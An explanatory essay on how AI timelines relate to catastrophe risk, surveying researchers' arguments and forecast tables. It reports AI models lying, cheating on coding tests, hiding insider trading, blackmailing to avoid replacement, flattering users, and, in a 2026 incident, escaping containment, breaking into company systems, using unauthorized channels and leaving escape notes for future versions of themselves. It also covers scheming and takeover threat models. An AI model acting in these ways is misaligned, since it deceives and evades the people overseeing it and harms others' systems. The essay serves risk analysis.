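When commenters pressed him in turn to name things AI won't be able to do soon, he offered three: inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data. Solving hard mathematical problems isn't on the list, and he expected AI to do very impressive things on problems that need no new concepts. His view is therefore harder to test than it first looks, because people can disagree about whether a concept is new or interesting. When questioned, he came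 to think that AI might form a few new concepts in a limited way, but he said this didn't much change his overall picture. His 2025 exchange with Demski came before the models of 2026, which are a harder test of his view than anything the two discussed.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on what can be predicted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue, without offering a long timeline, that people can predict how building superintelligence would end even if they can't predict when it will happen. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will end up. A beginner will lose to a strong chess program, though the beginner can't foresee the moves.

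Dates are much harder to foresee, even for the people doing the work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

Their case for the outcome runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they don't understand the result.
2. Many different goals would lead to good performance in training, so a very capable system will probably end up with goals that nobody intended.
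3. Most such goals are easier to achieve with the resources people depend on, and with nobody able to interfere.
4. A superintelligence would be able to get its way.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with something like present techniques and present understanding, and no step in their argument refers to a year. The argument therefore applies unchanged to developers in 2075 if they understand AI as poorly as developers do now, but not if they have learned how to choose an AI's goals.

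The comparison with ice makes the argument look stronger than it is. People can predict that ice will melt because physicists have tested thermodynamics for well over a century, and no theory of what goals trained AIs will have has been tested nearly as thoroughly. Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Someone can accept that training is imprecise and still think it gets close enough, or that developers will notice when it hasn't. Carlsmith's third premise is similar, and he gave it a probability of only 40%.

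People also dispute whether the argument needs a fast takeoff, since a slow one would let developers learn from weaker AIs first. The usual reply is that some AI will still be the first that could win a conflict with humanity. Methods that seemed to work on weaker AIs would get their first real test on that one, because the weaker AIs had reason to behave well anyway. Even if this reply is right, a slow takeoff should lower the risk somewhat by giving developers more evidence before that test.

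Yudkowsky has mostly objected to the recent surge of forecasts. He complains that people trade timelines like star signs, and he thought the title *AI 2027* would damage its makers' credibility when 2027 came. He and Soares want an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. They don't claim to know how much time is left, so they don't want governments to wait for a forecast to settle the question.

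### Byrnes's new paradigm

Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, agrees with Benson-Tilsen that language models lack something important, but he expects whatever replaces them to arrive with almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. For example, he thinks they won't be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Instead, he expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's.

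He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The brain's design is simple enough to fit in the human genome, and about eight billion copies of it are now running. People invented both farming and rockets with that same design.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train this algorithm to human level from scratch. Once the method exists but still looks irrelevant to AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* puts the figure in the millions. He expects this to take at most two years, and it could happen within a single training run.

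This is because the two kinds of AI would learn differently. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but imitation doesn't take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work out concepts for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero worked out chess and Go by playing against itself. The brain-like AI would look unimpressive for a long time. But once it could reach human level this way, Byrnes argues, a little more research and training could take it further. This takeoff would be fast even if AI never did any AI research, so it doesn't depend on how much each doubling of research effort improves software.

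He says the new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years (2030 to 2050, counting from mid-2025), though he doesn't spend much time on the question. If superintelligence is 25 years away, he thinks it is more likely to kill him than all other causes combined. People routinely plan that far ahead for retirement or climate change, and he thinks they should obviously plan for both ends of his range. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects that without a conceptual breakthrough, this kind of AI will be badly misaligned and will scheme against people.

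If he is right, several popular safety plans would do little. Governments could watch every giant data centre and still miss most of the tens of thousands of groups able to train such a system. Asking AI to help with alignment would fail too, because a brain-like AI good enough to help could much more easily invent superintelligence. Campaigns against language models could also backfire, since the researchers trying to replace these models can say they dislike them too.

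A commenter on the essay disputes how fast Byrnes expects progress to be. They expect someone to first build a worse version of the new paradigm, combine it with language models and run it on a huge cluster. That cluster would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had challenged his critics to say what would slow progress once the method worked at all. The commenter answers that early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses over a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a while.

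The commenter also reads the evidence from Go differently. Going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing. In general, the commenter expects a tenfold increase in computing to raise an AI that matches top humans by about 1.2 standard deviations. If that rate held throughout, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

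The underlying disagreement is whether a half-working version would be useful. If it would, companies will invest in it and outsiders will see the full version coming. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't be, because language models will already do everything that a half-working version can.

AI progress since then has changed his views only a little. In February 2026 he said that language models could do more than he would have guessed. He also stopped using the word "plateau", since a system can keep improving at some things and still never learn others, as chess programs do. He still doubts that language models can spend months or years building new concepts on their own earlier ones. He expects them to lock in their mistakes if they train on their own conclusions. He put the chance of doom at 90% when pressed for a number. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* about the popular story that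 language models have improved through a long series of better algorithms. He thinks the story is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks it is true because language models depend on data and computing, and that it wouldn't apply to brain-like AI.

### Being unable to rule out an early date

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues for caution from weaker premises. He claims that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He doesn't claim that it is near or that it will probably kill anyone, but he concludes that even a 1% chance of people building such a thing within a decade warrants urgent research and precautions.

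Even a small probability of catastrophe can mean a large expected loss, because so many lives are at stake. If transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving within the decade and a 10% chance of then killing everyone, the combined probability is one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives.

One commenter replies that 1% is too high. He argues that superintelligence might arrive in any of so many decades that each should get far less than 1% without specific evidence, and he thinks current methods aren't heading there. He points to Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do. The first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell answers that superintelligence is more likely to come in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone and some experts think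 superintelligence could come soon. He adds that Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have thought rapid progress unusually likely in their time and still been 99% sure that it would stall.

Another commenter calculates that a 25% chance over the next century is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five for the coming decade leaves 0.5%, which is below Chappell's threshold, but the commenter still thinks it seems worth worrying about.

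The first commenter's other objection is more serious, because it would hold even if he accepted the 1%. He says that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell says he doesn't know enough about safety research to settle this. His argument shows that the risk deserves serious consideration, but how much to spend on it depends on whether the spending would help. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen each name something to work on before AGI exists. Byrnes studies how the brain produces kindness and other social instincts, which he hopes will show how to build an AI that has them.

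### Whether decades of work would lower the risk

The obvious objection to all three positions is that someone who expects AGI in 2075 should be much less worried than someone who expects it in 2030, because researchers and governments would have decades more to prepare.

The size of the reduction depends on how quickly the work succeeds. In a simple model, researchers have the same chance of finding a solution each year, and a solution is never lost once found. The table gives the chance that they still have no solution when AI arrives.

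| Chance of a solution each year | AI arrives in 5 years | In 25 years | In 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 10% | 59% | 7% | 0.5% |

The arrival date hardly matters in the top row but matters more than almost anything else in the bottom row. People who expect late arrival and high risk must think the yearly chance is low, and they give different reasons for thinking so.

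Byrnes's reason is that most researchers are studying the wrong thing. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as a continuous path to superintelligence. If AGI instead comes from a new paradigm, as he expects, a lot of what they learn won't carry over. Twenty-five years could then include very little relevant work, and that work might become popular only in the last two. This reason fails if he is wrong about the new paradigm, because every year of work on language models would count.

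In Demski's exchange with Benson-Tilsen, an audience member compares AI safety to a game of whack-a-mole that ends at the first miss. Demski agrees, but says that people making AI more capable can try again whenever an experiment fails. More time therefore helps them reliably, while safety researchers need to find every fatal problem before the first superintelligence runs. That makes the safety problem harder, though extra years should still help safety researchers find more of the problems in advance.

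Benson-Tilsen thinks the problem is that people waste the time they have before transformative AI arrives. Nobody funds projects that take thirty years, so thirty years later they still haven't been done. Funders could change this next year.

Institutions might make better use of the time than researchers. If AGI needs giant data centres, thirty years is long enough to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections of those centres. In Byrnes's scenario, inspections help very little, and a longer wait could add to the compute overhang. Even without a longer wait, he expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs soon after the first one exists, which would make it easier for AI to survive without people.

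The writers in this section all see some value in extra time. Byrnes writes that he strongly prefers AGI to come later, because alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't ask for a halt if they thought the extra years couldn't be useful. But none of them finds a late date reassuring in itself. A forecaster who moves their median from 2035 to 2065 should lower their estimate of the risk only by as much as they expect the work done in those thirty years to reduce it.

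## Early arrival with low risk

Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues, sorts the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers or a ban might stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Or AI might become extremely powerful without destroying humanity, either because its goals don't lead it to or because people can detect and disable any system that would try. Anyone who expects very powerful AI by 2030 has mostly ruled out barriers and a ban, so to think a catastrophe is unlikely, they need to trust either the AI's goals or people's ability to control it.

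Some people are calm about the risk because they think AGI will change the world slowly even if it comes soon, leaving time to deal with problems. Others want AGI early because they think that improves the odds of a good outcome, though they may still think those odds are poor.

### The case that AI is easy to control

In their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

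Belrose and Pope point out that developers can read and adjust every number inside a neural network, while parents have to rely on praise, punishment and good examples. Most children still grow up reasonably kind, and Belrose and Pope expect developers to do better because their tools are much more precise. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning a murder, the parts of the network doing the planning would be wasted, so training would repurpose them to improve its performance. Developers can also run the same test many times, wiping the AI's memory after each run so that it can't adapt.

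Some people who expect transformative AI soon consider the risk low because they think AI will learn human values easily. They argue that these values can't be very complicated, since children pick up their society's values within a few years. Each generation of controllable AI could then help control the next, even after AI far exceeds human ability.

The argument about secret plans has a gap, because a plan to misbehave *after* training barely affects an AI's performance during training. An AI with the wrong goals might score well in order to get through training. Training would then improve its ability to score well without changing its goals.

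Byrnes, whose forecast of brain-like AI appears in the previous section, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He points out that developers can see all the numbers inside a model and still not understand them. If a language model reliably answers "apple", it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". He also thinks much of the essay applies only to AI trained like current language models. People can harbour a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, and their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. An AI that keeps learning after its tests, as people do, also becomes somewhat different from the AI that developers tested. Belrose answered that the argument covers any AI whose internals developers adjust directly, and that developers can let the AI keep learning during the tests to see what happens.

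Byrnes's objection to the 1% figure holds even if controlling AI is technically easy, because an easy method gets the risk down to 1% only if almost everyone uses it. Somebody may still build an AI with strong desires. They might do so to make money, win a war or see what happens, or because they think it wrong to build minds with no aspirations of their own. Obedient AIs would then coexist with ruthless ones, and the outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence.

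Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, questioned whether each generation of AI could make the next one safe. The process can continue if each generation makes its successor share human values. But developers might manage only to contain the successor by monitoring it closely while it works. Containment could fail, ending the process, once the AI does work that people and weaker AIs can't check.

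Pope had already argued against a popular reason for expecting such a break. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 prize in September 2023 for an essay on the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly spread to new domains while its good behaviour doesn't. People who expect this often cite humans, who went from foraging to spaceflight very quickly by evolution's standards. Pope argues that this happened because people began passing on what they had learned, which evolution had no way to do before. AI training already keeps what a model learns, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump. This weakens the analogy with evolution, though AI could still jump for some other reason.

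### What current models show

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning would produce aligned AI without any special effort. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, now thinks this is basically what is happening. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he says that current tools "will probably suffice", though he isn't fully convinced and gives no risk figure.

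Garriga-Alonso bases his view on how language models behave. In one test, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers used an illegal insider tip and then hid it. He thinks the agent had reasonably guessed what the managers wanted. When the instructions strongly discouraged insider trading, it almost never happened. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a simple lie detector, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Researchers have also seen far less cheating from reinforcement learning than he expected.

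He takes seriously the objection that today's AIs behave well because they are too weak to take over. But he says they are also too weak to hide their reasoning, and nobody has found them plotting a takeover. He doesn't see why they would suddenly start. These observations are decent evidence about the models people have studied, but weaker evidence about a model that has a realistic chance of taking over or reasons in ways people can't read.

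Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that he left his safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and recover, since progress is smooth and no single new model will be able to overpower everyone. The article also reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

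Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, has better measurements but draws a weaker conclusion. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that in early 2025 the models trained most heavily with reinforcement learning lied, cheated on coding tests and, in most cases, would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic then had one AI try to provoke bad behaviour in another, while a third judged the result. On this measure, its September 2025 model did much better than its May models, and its November model did better still. Fairly simple training data cut the blackmail and similar behaviour to roughly zero.

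Results from a company using AI judges to grade its own models are weak evidence, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Leike says Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was causing much of this detection, and the resulting model detected tests less often and behaved better. So the improvement probably wasn't just models behaving well because they detected a test.

But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he and Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing techniques wouldn't scale to superintelligence. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes that passage against the laboratories. He still considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, and plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough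 to be left to solve it. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. A reader adds that human scientists catch one another's mistakes because they work independently, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, holds a similar combination of views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and those of a typical person. He still thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do.

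Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on OpenAI's alignment team, is more optimistic. In *You will be OK* (2026), he predicts that AI will most likely improve most people's lives as much as all the progress since pre-industrial times has, but says he wouldn't trust anyone who guaranteed it. "Most likely" could mean 95% or 55%, so his prediction doesn't commit him to a low risk.

### AGI soon, transformation later

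Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon and aren't worried also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world (*Not all short timelines are created equal*, 2026).

She proposes measuring the disagreement with a thought experiment in which, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

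People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will spend some months improving its own software, while physical technology hardly changes, and then produce inventions in days or months that would have taken people centuries. In what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, AI must first automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. Outsiders would see this happening, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. She thinks most sceptics expect AI only to speed research up modestly, or to stop it slowing down.

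How much AI speeds up technological progress affects many other beliefs. If AI brings two years of progress per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI gets one year ahead in weapons. If it brings 400 years, the same lead puts the country 200 years ahead. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would also need something else to run its power stations and chip factories, such as self-replicating machines. Depending on the pace of progress, inventing these could take weeks or decades, and the AI would depend on people for roughly that long.

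Part of the gap may come from definitions. Cotra says people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, tend to mean something milder by AGI. Two people could expect the same AI capabilities in 2028 and disagree only about whether to call them AGI.

Her diagnosis is a guess about what other people believe, and she presents no survey to support it. It doesn't fit Belrose, Pope or Garriga-Alonso, who are optimistic about AI's values. She doesn't share the sceptics' view herself. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, she says there is a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will be as different from today's as today's is from the hunter-gatherers'.

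Ord accepts a limited version of the view that transformation will be slow. In a separate interview, he told Wiblin that an extraordinarily intelligent system created inside a data centre might still lack the skills to transform the economy right away. But he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he wants governments to prepare for that too.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect slow change, but they don't think AGI is useful to forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and eventually industries reorganise. The later stages happen only as fast as people and institutions adapt, however fast the research goes.

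Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Factories gained little productivity from electricity until about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect productivity gains from AI to take decades too, particularly in areas like medicine, where mistakes can kill people and users wait for evidence that a product is reliable.

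Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite belong among the people who expect early arrival with low risk. Cotra's typical sceptic accepts a date for AGI but disputes what will follow, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any such date marks a turning point. They argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do and isn't determined by its test results. Because they don't recognise any event as the arrival, their view doesn't fit a sum that combines timelines with risk using a probability of arrival in each period.

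People who hold this view would control AI much as engineers control other hazardous systems, by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. They worry about accidents, misuse and concentrated power, but consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that an AI that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody gave it an important one. That argument works for an AI that misunderstands instructions, but it doesn't rule out one that behaves well in small jobs in order to get bigger ones.

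Slow adoption also gives less protection against an AI that causes harm inside the company that built it. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or factories to buy it.

### Building early, and the views of laboratory leaders

OpenAI argues that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination, but the safest option can still be terrible. In the commenter's example of two possible worlds, accelerating was much better than the alternative but still left a 75% chance that humanity wouldn't survive.

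Someone who accepts this kind of argument could therefore build AI as fast as possible while being very worried about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this position. Forethought cites him as calling genius-level AI "almost certain" within about five years, and Transformer reports that he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Because he considers arrival almost certain, allowing for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive in that time would barely lower the 25%. He clearly belongs with those who expect early arrival and substantial risk, even though his company is building the technology.

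The figures that people do give cover different outcomes and assumptions:

| Who | Risk | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belrose and Pope | 1% | Human extinction from AI |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction from AI, with no further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment, given international coordination and heavy investment in safety |
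| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Greenblatt thinks the world could get the risk down to 7% if it tried hard, so that figure doesn't make him an optimist about the world as it is. Dalrymple's 5–8% is about the same as Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, which Carlsmith offered in 2021 as a reason for alarm. Dalrymple's figure sounds reassuring mainly because it is down from an earlier 40–50%.

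A low estimate doesn't require much confidence in any one safeguard. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment fails, a 40% chance that people then fail to catch the dangerous system, and a 50% chance that the system can then defeat humanity. The overall risk is 6%. But one cause could make all three safeguards fail. An AI far more capable than people might stay misaligned despite its training, evade its monitors and invent weapons quickly. If the last two probabilities are really 80% and 90% once alignment has failed, the risk is about 22%.

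### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, alignment and containment failed together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also communicated through unauthorized channels. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

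Scott Alexander collects reactions to the incident in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026). He relays a Reuters report that the AI was loose for almost a week before anyone caught it. Reuters' sources also described an agent that had left notes about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, apparently for later versions of itself, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. It was unclear at the time whether the notes or the tests were related to the attack.

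The incident can be read as reassuring. The models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged what they did. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought the model had simply done what it was asked. OpenAI shut down the research model and paused training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". By late July the company had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to help investigate (OpenAI, 2026). This is roughly what Garriga-Alonso expects to happen when developers fail, which is that they survive and learn from it.

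It is hard to call this a failure caught in time, because nobody stopped it. According to Alexander, the AI got everything it was looking for from Hugging Face and went back to its test. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to analyse the attack, but the model couldn't identify the attacker. In his earlier post, *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander gives OpenAI some credit for going public, but wonders whether it did so because law enforcement was already investigating. If so, other incidents may have gone undisclosed.

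The reduced safeguards also only partly excuse the incident. Companies have to weaken safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be, so their most capable models will sometimes run with less protection than the public versions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the incident, along with early evidence about its next model's hacking abilities, made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent, so the company evidently didn't think its existing safeguards were good enough.

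The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the attack did. Alexander replies that a town shouldn't conclude a hurricane is mild because its outermost clouds bring light rain. People already know that hacking can do great damage and that AI keeps improving, so they can learn little from one fairly harmless case about how bad later ones will be. Alexander is right about that, but the case is still some evidence of how companies respond, which matters to anyone relying on developers to learn from their failures.

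Another possible excuse is that OpenAI is careless. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* counts at least three high-profile failures in how the company trained its models, including a version of GPT-4o that learned from users' thumbs-up ratings to flatter them. Better use of known methods might have prevented these failures. But Byrnes's objection to Belrose and Pope applies here, since he argued that companies have to actually use a solution, including the companies in the greatest hurry.

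The incident counts most clearly against Garriga-Alonso's claim that models keep getting better at following their developers' intentions, and against his view that data-centre security isn't really a problem. His observation that nobody has caught an AI plotting to take over the world still holds, since breaking into a company during a test falls far short of that. Narayanan and Kapoor can treat the incident as a familiar kind of security lapse, with remedies such as tighter access and better monitoring. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the model responsible had never been on the market. The incident doesn't test the view that physical technology will change slowly, since the models needed only existing computers.

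How far the incident should move a risk estimate depends on how surprising it was. If a forecaster had put the risk at 5% and thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the estimate should rise to about 14%. An estimate of 1% should rise to about 3%. If the incident is only 1.2 times as likely in the dangerous world, 5% should rise to about 6%. Alexander had expected something like this all along and barely changed his mind. People who gave low estimates because they expected AI not to behave this way should change their minds the most.

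## Forecasts of risk by date of arrival

Most people who think an early AGI would be more dangerous don't say by how much. That would require a separate risk estimate for each period in which AGI might arrive, and few forecasters have published such estimates. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, noted that many surveys had asked about timelines or the chance of catastrophe, but he knew of none that asked how the risk varies with AGI's arrival date. He posted his own estimates that September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and invited readers to add theirs.

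### Lifland's estimates

Lifland put the overall risk of existential catastrophe at about 50% and divided the other 50% among three ways of avoiding it. He gave 10% to alignment being fairly easy, so that common-sense precautions are enough. He gave 20% to researchers solving it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs but little from governments. He gave the last 20% to the same hard work combined with coordination to slow AI down, which would give researchers plenty of time with systems that are useful to study but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

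He thought the arrival date hardly mattered if alignment is easy. It mattered most for the technical route, because extra years give researchers time to work and to recruit others. He was unsure how much a later arrival would help, though, since it might leave less time with strong systems. For the route that relies on coordination, he guessed that a later arrival was slightly better, but he wasn't sure. It would probably come with more warning incidents, but by then the leading developers might not care about alignment at all.

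Lifland then translated these intuitions "very roughly" into numbers. The last column shows the chance of arrival in each period multiplied by the risk given arrival in that period.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Contribution to overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
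| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The total matches his starting estimate of about 50%, but he chose the numbers with that estimate in mind, so the match shows only that they are consistent.

His conditional risks fall slowly as the arrival date gets later. If he had become certain in 2022 that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his overall risk estimate would have risen from 50.45% to only 60%. More than a third of the 50.45% came from arrivals after 2060, the period he rated safest, because he thought such a late arrival quite likely.

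The gentle slope still implies a large change in researchers' chance of success. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 40% if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s to 55% if it arrives after 2060. If the easy case stays at 10% and the coordination route at 20% whatever the date, the technical route has to rise from 10% to 25%. Researchers working without much outside help would then be two and a half times as likely to succeed.

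### Other people's curves

About 40 readers of the thread entered answers for each period. They had found it on two forums where people often discuss AI risk, so they were probably more worried than most. In October 2022 Metaculus opened a version of the question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The table compares Lifland's estimates with the readers' median answers and the values Metaculus showed in October and November 2025. Kokotajlo voted twice by mistake, so the medians include him only once.

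| AGI arrives | Lifland | Readers of the thread | Metaculus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 65% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 46% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 34% | 15% |

The Metaculus values are probably medians too, which the platform normally displays, but it isn't clear how many people forecast them. They may not be very stable. The lowest value on the question was 9.3% in July 2025, when Michael Dickens (2025) checked it for *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, and 15% by October. Little that happened in those three months should have changed anyone's mind about AGI arriving decades from now, so a few new forecasts may have been enough to move the value.

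All three columns fall, but in different patterns. Lifland's risk estimate drops by five percentage points from each period to the next. On Metaculus, almost all of the fall comes before 2060, so the estimated risk differs a lot between AGI arriving in 2028 and in 2035, but hardly at all between 2050 and 2080. Forecasters might produce this pattern if they think that about fifteen years of preparation would make a big difference and that later years would add little.

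The readers disagreed much more about how dangerous AGI is than about how the danger changes with its arrival date. For arrival between 2025 and 2030, their answers ranged from 3% to 99%. Pope, who later co-wrote *AI is easy to control*, gave 6% for that period and 4% for arrival after 2060. Between the same two periods, the researcher Katja Grace's estimate fell from 12% to 4%, Greenblatt's from 53% to 28%, and Kokotajlo's from 90% to 50%. Greenblatt's lowest estimate for these periods is more than four times Pope's highest, so changing Pope's timeline could not bring the two into agreement.

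Two readers thought a late arrival would be clearly more dangerous than one in the late 2020s. One of them put the risk at 36% for arrival before 2030 and 63% for arrival after 2060. Someone who worries mainly about a growing compute overhang, or about more developers joining the race, could reasonably make such a forecast.

### How much the timeline matters

To see what the slope does to overall risk, take two invented timelines. The early one gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2025–2029, 45% in the 2030s, 15% in 2040–2059 and 10% after that. The late one gives the same periods 10%, 25%, 30% and 35%. Both assume that AGI does arrive eventually, and by 2100 in the Metaculus case. The early timeline with Lifland's risks works out as

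**0.30 × 60% + 0.45 × 55% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.10 × 45% = 54.75%**

and the other combinations work the same way.

| Risk curve | Early timeline | Late timeline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | 54.8% | 50.5% | 4.3 points |
| Metaculus | 31.5% | 22.1% | 9.4 points |
| Readers of the thread | 61.7% | 49.2% | 12.5 points |
| Any flat curve | No change | No change | 0 points |

The early timeline gives a 75% chance of AGI before 2040, and the late one only 35%. On Lifland's curve, switching from one to the other changes the overall risk estimate by about four percentage points, which is less than most people's uncertainty about the risk. On the Metaculus curve, the risk is almost 50% higher under the early timeline than under the late one.

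Moving ten percentage points of probability from the last period to the first raises overall risk by a tenth of the difference between the two periods' conditional risks. The increase is 1.5 points for Lifland, 3.5 for Metaculus and 4 for the readers.

Changing the curve affects the risk more than changing the timeline does. Replacing Lifland's curve with the Metaculus one lowers the risk by 23 points with the early timeline and by 28 with the late one. So if one person puts the risk at 55% and another at 22%, different timelines may explain a small part of the gap, but most of it comes from how dangerous they think AGI would be in any given year.

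### Learning the date and changing it

The curves don't show how much a delay would reduce the risk, because an early date is also a sign that AGI was easy to build, and a pause wouldn't change that. On Metaculus the risk is 50% for arrival in the late 2020s and 28% for arrival in the 2030s, but it doesn't follow that a ten-year pause would cut the risk by 22 points.

An extreme case, in which the arrival date itself has no effect on the danger, shows how large the error can be. Suppose AGI is either easy to build, which makes takeoff fast and the risk 60%, or hard to build, which makes takeoff gradual and the risk 20%. A forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of arrival before 2030 is 40% if AGI is easy to build and 10% if it is hard.

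| | AGI arrives before 2030 | AGI arrives later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that this happens | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that AGI was easy to build, given this | 80% | 40% |
| Risk, given this | 52% | 36% |

This forecaster would correctly put the risk at 52% for the earlier period and 36% for the later one. The estimate is 16 points lower for the later period even though the example assumes that delay does not reduce risk. If a government saw that AGI was about to arrive in 2028 and delayed it by ten years, the risk would still be 52%.

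Real curves presumably mix the two effects. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* describes a world in which transformative AI arrives about a decade later than in a 2027 scenario. By then, AI at least as good as today's will have spread through the economy, and governments and companies will be used to it and probably better at adopting more advanced systems. A pause could bring about some of that if people kept using existing AI. Forethought also expects progress after AI automates AI research to be slower in that world than in the 2027 one. A pause wouldn't necessarily slow that progress, since the slowness may reflect how hard the remaining problems are.

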